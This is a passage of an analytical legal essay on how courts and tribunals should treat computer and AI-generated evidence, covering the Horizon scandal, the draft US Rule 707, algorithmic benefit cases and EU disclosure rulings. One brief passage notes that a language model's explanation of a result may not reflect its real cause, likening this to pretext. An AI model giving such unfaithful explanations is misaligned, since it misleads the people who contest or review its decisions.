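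Generative AI makes it harder to tell how much of a report is the official's own account. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis noted body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief description and some images. She thought this might help explain why agents' reports did not match the footage. When a model drafts a report, the official's signature is weaker evidence that the official remembers the events it describes.

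### Section 69 and the computer presumption

English judges had long presumed that devices such as speedometers and traffic lights were working unless there was evidence that they were not. In 1984 Parliament made an exception for computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, a party could use a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only by showing that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

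The courts did not make this requirement hard to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted the evidence of a store detective who knew how the tills worked, though she was not a computer expert. Defendants could still use the section for technical arguments. *DPP v McKeown* (1997) reached the House of Lords because the clock in a breath-testing machine was more than an hour wrong, though the error had no effect on the machine's measurement of alcohol.

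The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main cause of error, people entering the wrong data. Someone who received a document from another organisation's computer might also have no way to vouch for that computer. The Commission thought repeal was safe because most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from the data entered. If a defendant found evidence of a fault, the prosecution would have to deal with it.

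The repeal took effect in April 2000, and the common-law presumption then applied to computers as well. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. The defendant therefore has a burden of production, while the prosecution keeps the burden of persuasion. The defendant's burden can be harder to meet than it sounds, because it requires access to some evidence of a fault.

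### How Horizon defendants had to find the fault

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu built and ran it. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold, without using machine learning. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who ran them under contract.

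A fault that came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, shows how Horizon could report a loss that had not happened. A sub-postmaster recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash at an outreach branch. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon counted the same cash four times. Its records then showed £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's investigation found 112 such incidents over about five years.

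A sub-postmaster had to declare that her cash matched Horizon's figure before she could start a new accounting period. If it did not match, she could pay the difference herself, call the Post Office's helpline, or sign a false figure to keep the branch open. Signing a false figure exposed her to a charge of false accounting, even if no money was missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions for correcting it. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, charged her with theft although its investigator had found no evidence of it. It dropped that charge after she admitted false accounting, so no jury considered whether Horizon was right.

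Those who went to trial had to point to some evidence that Horizon had failed. A sub-postmaster could print her own branch's recent transactions, but Fujitsu held the full audit records, the log of known errors and the reports from other branches. Its engineers could also change branch accounts remotely without telling the sub-postmaster, and the Post Office denied this for years. Her best evidence would have been that others had the same trouble, but the Post Office told many sub-postmasters that they were the only one.

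Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, contested the Post Office's charge that she had stolen about £74,600. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data, and her expert suggested ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but he lacked the records to show that it had. In October 2010 the prosecutor argued to the jury that she would have been aware of any computer problem, the same assumption the Law Commission had made in 1997. Around that time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a fault in a newer version of Horizon that showed branches a balanced account while the central records showed a loss. The jury convicted Misra, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

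Civil law could be even harsher. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, he could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. The judge held in 2007 that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. He could not, and the judge concluded that Horizon was "working properly in all material respects". Castleton owed about £23,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 for the Post Office's costs, which bankrupted him.

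Over 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Hamilton, Misra and 37 others. It said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove there had been none. Parliament later quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

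### Why a reliable computer can still be wrong in court

The best argument for presuming that a machine's output is correct is that computers are nearly always right. This can be true of a system as a whole and still be badly misleading about the cases that reach a court.

Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts in a month. Thieves cause shortfalls at 20 of them, a software fault causes false shortfalls at another 20, and the rest balance. The software is right about 9,980 branches, or 99.8 percent. But investigators look only at the 40 branches with shortfalls, and the software is wrong about half of those. A jury that hears only the 99.8 percent figure will greatly overestimate the chance that the defendant took the money.

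The Post Office's expert in the 2019 case, Robert Worden, used averages across the whole network to argue that Horizon was unlikely to have caused the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected that approach. The more useful figure is the share of the shortfalls reported by Horizon that were real. Data matching raises the same problem, because an agency sends letters only to people whose records disagree. Correct matches for most people are no evidence that the mismatches are genuine.

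### Reform in Britain

In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how hard it was to rebut. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The distinction is sensible for text messages but less convincing for breathalysers, which have to calculate an alcohol level from a sensor's signal.

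In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, presented the amendment as a safeguard against another Horizon. By 10 March she had replaced it with a narrower version, also printed by Parallel Parliament, which would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservative opposition, said that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear".

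Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment that day because the minister had promised to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, asked whether civil procedure, which governs cases like Castleton's, would change as well. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how a person could challenge a faulty system "without having proper access to the system" behind the evidence.

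At its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Members approved amendments to the hearsay rules in Part 20, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The aim was to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility", according to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda*.

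Those conditions come from the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business documents, and section 129 covers statements by machines. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on it must prove that the information was accurate. Better compliance would therefore help when someone has typed in the wrong amount, but not in a case like Dalmellington, where the sub-postmaster had entered the right amount of cash. Section 129 does not require proof that a program processed accurate information correctly, and it expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

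Procedure rules may also be the wrong way to remove a common-law presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* records that members discussing expert witnesses agreed their rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The same difficulty probably applies here. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee signed that day, did not change Part 20. The committee scheduled further meetings for 24 July and 2 October. The Victims and Courts Bill has become law without Chakrabarti's clause.

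### The American draft rule

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable. The rule covers AI that an expert relies on, but it does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without a witness or through a non-expert witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafted a new Rule 707 to cover such output and published it for comment in August 2025.

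The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The revised draft applies when a party offers AI evidence without an expert, but the same opinion from a human would require one. The party must show that, more likely than not, the output will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

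Ordinarily it would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low rate of error. The committee's draft note also says what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
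- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works

Suppose prosecutors offer a face match through the officer who ran the search. Under the draft, the officer's testimony that the app is usually right would not be enough. The prosecutors would need to show how well the app performs on photographs like the one searched, perhaps taken at night, and on people of the defendant's age and ethnicity. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, though an expert could overcome this with evidence of how developers trained the system and studies showing few errors. I think this exception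 is right because a person can test a machine on cases with known answers without understanding its internal workings, and a sensible-sounding explanation may accompany a wrong answer.

Furman reports that most commenters found the original phrase "machine-generated" too broad. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence, but defines it as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. Read literally, that definition might cover Centrelink's averaging formula, though the rule would probably not apply to such a formula if a court saw it as arithmetic that needed no expert.

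The commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary and whether there was yet a problem to solve. Some thought the committee should wait to see how AI developed, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee decided to have technology experts vet the draft in the autumn before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

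US Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms*, published in August 2026, proposes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but does not include Rule 707. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, says the committee scheduled an October symposium to ask whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

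The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks that hearsay law offers a better solution. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his argument that witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, so they should not be free to repeat what an AI told them either. Courts would then use the exceptions to the hearsay rule to decide which AI evidence to admit. Arbuthnot likewise told the Lords that evidence from a computer "is hearsay". The committee objects that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That is a reason for caution about machine evidence, but a party who wants to use it still needs another way to show that it is reliable, which Rule 707 would supply.

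### Would proof bring the courts to a halt?

British ministers from both main parties have defended the presumption on practical grounds. Kidron quoted two of them in the Lords, according to Parallel Parliament. Viscount Camrose had said that almost all criminal cases relied on computer evidence to some extent, and Baroness Jones had warned of "unnecessary delays". Prosecutors would have to abandon many sound cases if they had to call an engineer about every phone and speed camera.

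This is a strong objection to reviving section 69 in its old form. It is much weaker against Chakrabarti's second amendment, which would have required nothing for evidence that nobody challenged or reasonably could challenge. The minister had told Arbuthnot that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, that German systems must pass formal tests, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot observed that the criminal courts in those countries still functioned. The comparison is encouraging, but it is rough because proving that nobody has altered a file does not prove that the program that produced it worked correctly.

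A court could discourage empty challenges by requiring a reason for doubt, as the American committee's working draft on deepfakes does. Under the draft, someone who says that a recording is fake must first produce enough evidence to support such a finding. Only then must the other side prove that the recording is more likely than not genuine. This can work for a recording that both parties can examine. For a program that only one party can inspect, the same rule would put the challenger in Misra's position. The threshold should be lower in that case, and a specific account of why the figure is wrong should be enough.

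Another objection is that the presumption did not cause the Horizon convictions. The Post Office knew of faults and failed to disclose them. If it had disclosed them, defendants could have rebutted the presumption, and many cases would never have started. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions largely because of failures of investigation and disclosure.

The history of section 69 gives this objection some support. Some Post Office branches used an accounting program called Capture in the 1990s, before Horizon, when section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first appeal over a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. A formal duty to prove that a computer worked evidently did not protect everyone. Long after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu employees also kept using its wording in standard witness statements, which said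 that the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information. A prosecutor could have met the old requirement with the same standard statement.

But the presumption made it easier for the Post Office to keep fault reports undisclosed. Because it did not have to prove that Horizon worked, it had little reason to collect the reports. It could also treat a request for them as a fishing expedition unless the defendant identified a particular fault, which the defendant needed the reports to do. A duty to prove reliability would have helped only if courts had demanded the error log and test results instead of a signed assurance. Reformers therefore need to change both the burden and the evidence that can discharge it.

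### Three kinds of system, three levels of proof

Section 69, the computer presumption and Rule 707 do not directly bind most benefit, tax or immigration tribunals. American benefit hearings and immigration courts do not have to follow the Federal Rules of Evidence. The US Tax Court generally must, but in its simplified procedure for small disputes the judge may admit any evidence with probative value. The café worker could choose that procedure for her $1,440 dispute.

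These bodies therefore usually decide how much a machine's output proves, rather than whether to admit it. A tribunal member who has little other evidence and a printout that states its result without qualification may in effect apply the computer presumption without saying so. A legislature or a senior tribunal could replace that habit with a rule that varies with the system.

The presumption should stay for ordinary instruments and simple calculations. A tribunal can assume a server recorded the right date for an online claim or a program calculated 12 percent of $10,000 correctly. Errors are rare, and the person affected can usually check the result with a calculator or a screenshot. If she gives a specific reason for doubt, such as a confirmation email with an earlier date, the agency should have to prove the output is correct.

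Fixed-rule programs and data matching should require more evidence, because a systematic error is hard to see from a single file. Horizon belongs in this category, even though it looked like a shop till. Before relying on the output, the agency should have to produce the records it compared, the rule it applied and the errors it knows the system makes. It could prepare most of this once and attach it to every case. For the café worker, the file would show that the program had only a yearly total and divided it evenly. She could then see what to dispute without hiring an expert, and the agency would have to persuade the tribunal that she was overpaid.

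The output of a machine-learning system should never be presumed correct. An agency that relies on a voice match, a face match or a model's estimate of income should have to prove that the system is accurate for that use by validating it on cases like the one before the tribunal. A fraud risk score would usually fail this test as evidence of fraud, though officials could still use it to choose whom to investigate. A language model's summary should carry no weight beyond that of the documents it cites, which the tribunal can read for itself.

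The most serious difficulty is deciding which category a system belongs to. Agencies will describe their software as simple, and many systems combine several kinds. The English tests involved voice recognition, two human listeners and a database that linked recordings to names. The rule should apply to each part that the result depends on, so a candidate who accepts the voice match can still require proof that the recording was hers. When the category is unclear, a tribunal could ask whether the person can check the result from records she already has. If she cannot, the tribunal should not presume the result is right.

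## What the agency must disclose before a person can answer

Placing the burden of proof on the agency does little for the café worker if she cannot see how it calculated the $3,000. If its letter gives only the total, she can only repeat that she reported every shift. She cannot object that the program spread a year's wages evenly, because she doesn't know that it did. Sub-postmasters had the same problem with Horizon, because Fujitsu held the fault records.

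An agency that formally has to prove its case can still win by sending a person its figure and the tax record, because the burden of production then passes to her and she has nothing specific to say in reply. Anyone who allocates the burden of proof therefore also has to decide what the agency must show her first.

### What each kind of disclosure can reveal

| What the agency discloses | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
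|---|---|---|
| The data it used about her | Another person's record, a wrong amount or wrong dates | A bad formula applied to correct data |
| The rule or score, with the calculation | A rule that does not match the statute, such as averaging | A fault that the worked figures do not show |
| The reasons for the decision | An irrelevant or mistaken ground | Anything the writer of the reasons did not know |
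| Error rates from validation | A system that is often wrong about people like her | Whether it is wrong about her |
| The source code | A programming mistake that departs from the official rule | Bad data, or a bad pattern that a model learned from data |
| A working copy of the system | Results that change when they should not, or fail to change when they should | Any error that she does not think to test for |

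To answer a debt that comes from data matching, a person usually needs only the data and the calculation. The source code would be useless to the café worker without an expert. With machine learning, the code mainly shows how developers trained the model. An expert would learn more from error rates and a working copy of the model.

Finding a systematic error usually takes information about the whole system, not just one person's file, as litigation in Idaho showed.

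### Idaho's disability budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities who received Medicaid-funded care at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Around 2011, many of them learned that Idaho had cut their budgets. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy and works for an engineering firm, saw his budget fall from $52,000 a year in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012.

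The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the state set the budgets. An assessor interviewed each person and recorded how much help they needed with tasks such as eating and dressing. Software then applied a fixed formula that the state had built from statistics on earlier participants. For one woman, the formula started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments.

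The statistics were poor. The state began with 3,512 records and could use only 733 of them, about a fifth. It threw out some 1,300 as plainly wrong, and another listed a participant's budget as $24 million. One region of the state was under-represented. Officials estimated that the formula gave between 10 and 15 percent of participants too little, but they never checked the actual number. While the state still let a person reconsider the software's figure, 62 percent of the reconsidered budgets went up. People with low budgets were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so this does not mean that 62 percent of all budgets were too low.

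The state at first refused to share the formula, and its notices did not explain why a budget had fallen. It also kept the assessor's scoring booklet, which was about 20 pages long, out of appeal hearings. The assessor copied scores by hand from the booklet onto worksheets, where a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them or show them to the hearing officer. Chief Judge Lynn Winmill thought it would be impossible to prove an error in the booklet under those conditions, and the state did not argue otherwise.

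Winmill held in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. He ordered the state to plan how to improve the formula, test it regularly and let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet at hearings. In a partial settlement, the state also agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods.

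Participants could not have learned from their own files that the state had discarded most of its records. The plaintiffs' lawyers found this out by questioning the state's analyst under oath and hiring their own expert. When Winmill awarded them $400,234 in fees for four years of work, he said that understanding the budget tool had been crucial to their success. The state could have published the same facts for far less when it introduced the tool.

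Many participants would have needed help to use the information. Almost 39 percent had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Winmill therefore required the state to obtain a commitment from a competent helper before confirming a cut. Disclosure does not give people a fair chance to reply if they cannot understand it, and in that case it should not count towards shifting any burden.

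### Arkansas's care hours

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state switched to a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into tiers by fixed rules and gave each tier a set number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition had not changed. The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* alleged an average cut of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of the case.

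The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) gives the absurd example of an amputee whose care the system reduced because he or she had no "foot problems". The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation also exposed coding mistakes. The installed version did not account for diabetes problems, and a separate mistake in how it handled cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. A person could have found the flaw in the "foot problems" rule by reading the official rules, but finding the coding mistakes required access to the software the vendor had installed.

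The *Ledgerwood* ruling was based on inadequate public notice, not on any of these errors. According to Midpage (2017), a case-summary service, the plaintiffs argued that the state's public notice of its new rules had not mentioned the new way of setting hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court agreed in November 2017 that they would probably win on that point and upheld a temporary order protecting their hours. The following May, according to Associated Press (2018), a judge told the state to stop using the formula for about 8,000 people until it had properly adopted a rule.

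People who win a case over public notice can't stop the state from adopting the same system again. Four days after losing, Arkansas issued an emergency rule to keep using its system. A judge blocked that too, and about five months later the state brought back an amended version through the ordinary procedure. The state had some grounds for its position. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says that federal officials approved the program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Nurses can be inconsistent, and a published formula treats people with the same answers alike. But the public could not point out that the formula overlooked amputees until the state told them it was changing the method.

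In a separate federal case, according to Brown and colleagues, an Arkansas judge required the state's individual letters to identify the particular health assessment answers that led to a cut, but not to explain generally how the algorithm worked. The state had already handed over the algorithm during the litigation. West Virginia, by contrast, had kept secret the factors in its formula and how much each counted. A federal court there ruled in 2016 that participants needed enough information to evaluate the method, and in 2018 it approved a notice that briefly explained how the state calculated the budget and why it had changed.

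The Idaho court rejected three versions of the state's notice. The last version let an assessor tick a box to indicate that she had "verified" an improvement in someone's ability to dress, without disclosing that she was relying on another person's comment. Even if the notice listed every score, the participant would not know whose account to dispute.

### Houston's teachers

The Houston school district used a statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and relied on the results when deciding whom to dismiss. The model, EVAAS, belonged to the software company SAS, which treated its program as a trade secret. Teachers received their scores and some general information about the method, but neither they nor an expert they hired could recalculate a score.

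In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. The teachers had a protected interest in their jobs, and without the data and the program behind their scores, they could not find out whether they had lost those jobs because of a mistake. They did not have to show that any particular score was wrong. The judge relied on an earlier case in which the government dismissed air traffic controllers after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested.

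The district did not correct mistakes in teachers' scores because each score depended on all the others. Fixing one meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which was expensive and might change other scores. That is a good reason to find mistakes before publishing the scores, but a poor reason to leave a known mistake in place. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

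The ruling protects people from being judged by a number they cannot check, but it did not establish that the model was inaccurate or order the district to reveal anything. An agency that loses such a case can stop using the system, and the people it has already judged may never learn whether their results were right.

### What goes wrong, and who notices

Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* examines the dockets of 71 federal and state court cases that challenged algorithms in disability, unemployment and food assistance. It finds that the failures arise when somebody turns a statute into a program and the result departs from the law. The study traces this to flawed data, poor design choices, and limits built into such systems. Idaho's discarded records are an example of flawed data, and Arkansas's treatment of amputees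 looks like a poor design choice. A formula that cannot account for an unusual person illustrates the built-in limits.

These categories are useful for deciding what to disclose. A claimant needs records to find flawed data and the rule to find a poor design choice. When the problem is a built-in limit, it helps most to know what the system did not consider. The 71 cases cannot show how common each problem is, because they include only people who suspected an error and found a way to sue.

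*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), an earlier dissertation, found that claimants often realised something was wrong because the result contradicted their past experience. Ledgerwood knew he needed as much help as the year before. A first-time applicant has no earlier figure to compare, so she would find the same error much harder to spot. The dissertation also describes hearings as largely futile for finding errors, because claimants lacked an explanation and did not understand how the system had reached its result.

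When such cases do reach court, the results are mixed. Brown and colleagues reviewed ten years of litigation, interviewed lawyers and plaintiffs, and found that relief was almost always delayed and could be temporary. Disclosure that depends on a lawsuit therefore comes too late for most of the people who need it.

### Dutch and European courts

The Dutch courts have linked disclosure more directly to the authority's own case. AERIUS is software that uses a scientific model, not machine learning, to calculate how much nitrogen from farms, roads and factories will fall on protected nature sites. Environmental groups challenged livestock farm permits that relied on its calculations. In May 2017 the Council of State observed that such software can work as a black box and leave the parties in unequal positions. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions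 behind the calculations fully, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that the public could check the model and challenge the permits with reasons.

In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to property tax. Municipalities value large numbers of houses with software that uses sale prices and features such as size and condition. If an owner wants to check an automated valuation, the municipality must let her inspect the choices, data and assumptions behind it. The municipality must also show in court that its valuation is not too high, which will be hard if it cannot explain how it chose and adjusted the comparable sales. The owner still has to raise an objection, but she can base it on something specific, such as a comparison with a house that has an extra bedroom.

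These rulings address systematic errors better than the American cases about individual notices do. A wrong assumption about nitrogen affects every permit, and a wrong adjustment for bedrooms affects a whole neighbourhood. Publishing the assumption lets one competent objector find the mistake for everyone. But publication only works if somebody checks it, and people with benefit debts usually lack the expertise that environmental groups have.

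In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment suggested that she might not pay. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data had been used and how. The court said that a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

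That makes sense if the aim is to help someone understand a decision, but recent research is fairly discouraging about whether it also helps her prove the decision wrong.

### Why an explanation may not be enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two things a person might want from an explanation. She may accept the decision and want to know what to change to get a better result next time. Or she may think the decision is wrong and want evidence to overturn it. Most research on explaining machine learning helps with the first aim, but someone disputing a debt has the second.

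The European judges suggested a kind of explanation usually called a counterfactual. Suppose a model flags the café worker for fraud, and the agency tells her that it would have cleared her if she had worked there for eleven months instead of ten. She objects that two people who differ only by a month should get the same answer. If she is right, the model must have made a mistake about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which. The model may have correctly flagged her and wrongly cleared the eleven-month worker.

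Freiesleben and colleagues prove that other common methods have similar limits. One, called LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a particular case. It could show that reporting more income raised the probability of wrongdoing that the model assigned to her, which seems backwards. Under certain conditions, this proves that the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near her case, but the decision about her could still be right. Another method, Anchors, finds a few facts that nearly always produce the same result, and it has the same limitation.

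They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that the agency used wrong information about the person and that correct information would change the result. To find this out, she needs to see her data and rerun the system with corrected values. If a fixed rule determines the benefit, she could use a worksheet instead.

She could also offer relevant evidence that the system never considered, such as bank deposits that match her reported shifts. On average, an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes with extra evidence than without it. The agency's model cannot use the deposits, so she may have to explain why they matter. A tribunal that decides the case afresh can weigh them directly, but a right to submit evidence is of very little use if the official who receives it must follow the model's output.

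The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, including the random numbers that start the process. Suppose they train 100 models that differ only in these choices and are about equally accurate, and 70 flag the café worker while 30 clear her. Then 30 models are wrong if her recorded facts warrant a flag, and 70 are wrong if they do not. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

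The disagreement among the models shows that an arbitrary choice by the developers may have decided her case. An agency that must prove fraud should not be able to rely on such a result without other evidence. The disagreement does not mean that her own flag has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The calculation concerns the choice of a model before anyone knows its answer, and if the facts warrant a flag, all 70 models that flagged her are right.

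Comparing models trained on the same data can expose arbitrary choices, but it can miss a systematic error in that data. If Idaho had trained 100 models on the same 733 records, they might all have underestimated the needs of the same people. The agency would still have to validate the system even if the models agreed.

The framework also assumes that the decision-maker wants to correct mistakes by its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial and leave open who should provide the evidence in those cases. Disputes over benefit debts are often adversarial. Centrelink kept averaging after tribunals had told it what was wrong, so a person who has the right evidence may still need someone outside the agency to act on it.

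Language models add a further problem because the explanations they generate for a result may not reflect what produced it. The Regulatory Review compares this to the legal problem of pretext, where an official gives an acceptable reason for a decision made on other grounds. If an agency asks a language model to explain why it flagged the café worker, she could disprove every reason in the explanation without addressing the actual cause.

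### Trade secrets and the threat to leave

Companies have a fair interest in keeping competitors from copying their work. In *K.W.* the publisher of the scoring booklet said disclosure would cause it substantial losses and let people prepare their answers in advance. Winmill thought the state could address most of these concerns by releasing only the relevant pages, under a court order limiting their use. The Houston judge let the company keep its algorithm secret, but said that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of relying on it.

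The judges in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically refuse access when a trade secret is involved. This procedure stops companies from judging their own claims, but a judge who examines a model alone may not recognise an error. It would usually be better to let the person's expert examine it too, under a duty of confidentiality.

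Idaho later discovered how much power a vendor can have. The state planned to replace its old tool with one owned by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. The new tool scored 49 items by the type, frequency and daily amount of support a person needed. Its user's manual listed what assessors should consider when scoring items such as "interacting with community members". The plaintiffs wanted participants whose budgets fell to be able to see the manual on request when deciding whether to appeal.

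The association refused to allow this "under any circumstances", although it sold the manual on its public website. In April 2023 it gave notice that it would not renew its contract with the company that carried out Idaho's assessments. The state asked the court to keep the manual from participants so that it could continue using the tool. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale declined in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). She reasoned that participants might need the manual to question an assessor's scores, and that a complete ban would leave them with a "black box". She suggested that the parties could instead agree to provide independent assessors who had access to the manual and could testify for participants.

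The state's worry was reasonable, because losing the tool would further delay a case that was already eleven years old. But the state had chosen the tool without first securing the right to explain it to the people whose care depended on it. If courts allow a contract to limit disclosure, agencies will have little reason to negotiate better terms. An agency can protect itself by negotiating access before it buys the system, while the vendor still wants the sale. If it doesn't, the agency should bear the consequences of the secrecy, rather than a disabled person who never saw the contract.

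### Fraudsters and the rules

Agencies also fear that disclosure will help people cheat. This is a serious concern when an agency is choosing whom to investigate. If it announced that it ignored income gaps below $500, some people would under-report by $499. The agency can reasonably keep such thresholds secret, as long as it does not treat a flag as proof.

The argument is much weaker for the rules that determine what a person is owed. Those rules are supposed to come from public law, and telling the café worker which wage records the agency compared doesn't help her change those records. Needs assessments fall in between, since someone who knows how assessors award points could exaggerate. The Idaho plaintiffs tried to address this by asking for the manual only after the assessment. This compromise is sensible but imperfect, because Idaho repeats the assessments every year and participants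 can talk to one another. Still, an assessor can observe the person and check medical records, so coaching seems a smaller danger than an error that nobody can challenge.

### When secrecy should move the burden

Disclosure duties are weak if an agency can ignore them and still win. A European case that predates this software suggests a stronger response. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, gave workers in the same grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees did not know how managers had calculated the supplements. Their union could show only that men earned on average 6.85 percent more than women.

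In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system completely lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. Otherwise the women would have had to identify the fault in a system that only their employer understood.

The case concerned equal pay. Its rule does not automatically apply to a benefit debt or a care budget, but its reasoning fits both well. A participant in Idaho could not explain what was wrong with the formula, but she could have pointed out that people who reviewed its results raised 62 percent of them. That figure would not prove that her own budget was too low. If the state also refused to disclose the formula, though, it would be reasonable to require the state to justify her budget with evidence independent of the formula.

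*Danfoss* requires figures about a group, which a person with a single debt letter does not have. The union could collect wage figures from many employees, but people who receive debt letters usually do not know one another. Agencies should therefore publish how often they change each system's decisions on review, and why. They already have the results, and publishing them would reveal no code and give little help to anyone trying to cheat. The café worker could then show a tribunal that the program had been wrong about other shift workers, even if she could not explain the errors.

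## What happens when evidence is missing or no one replies

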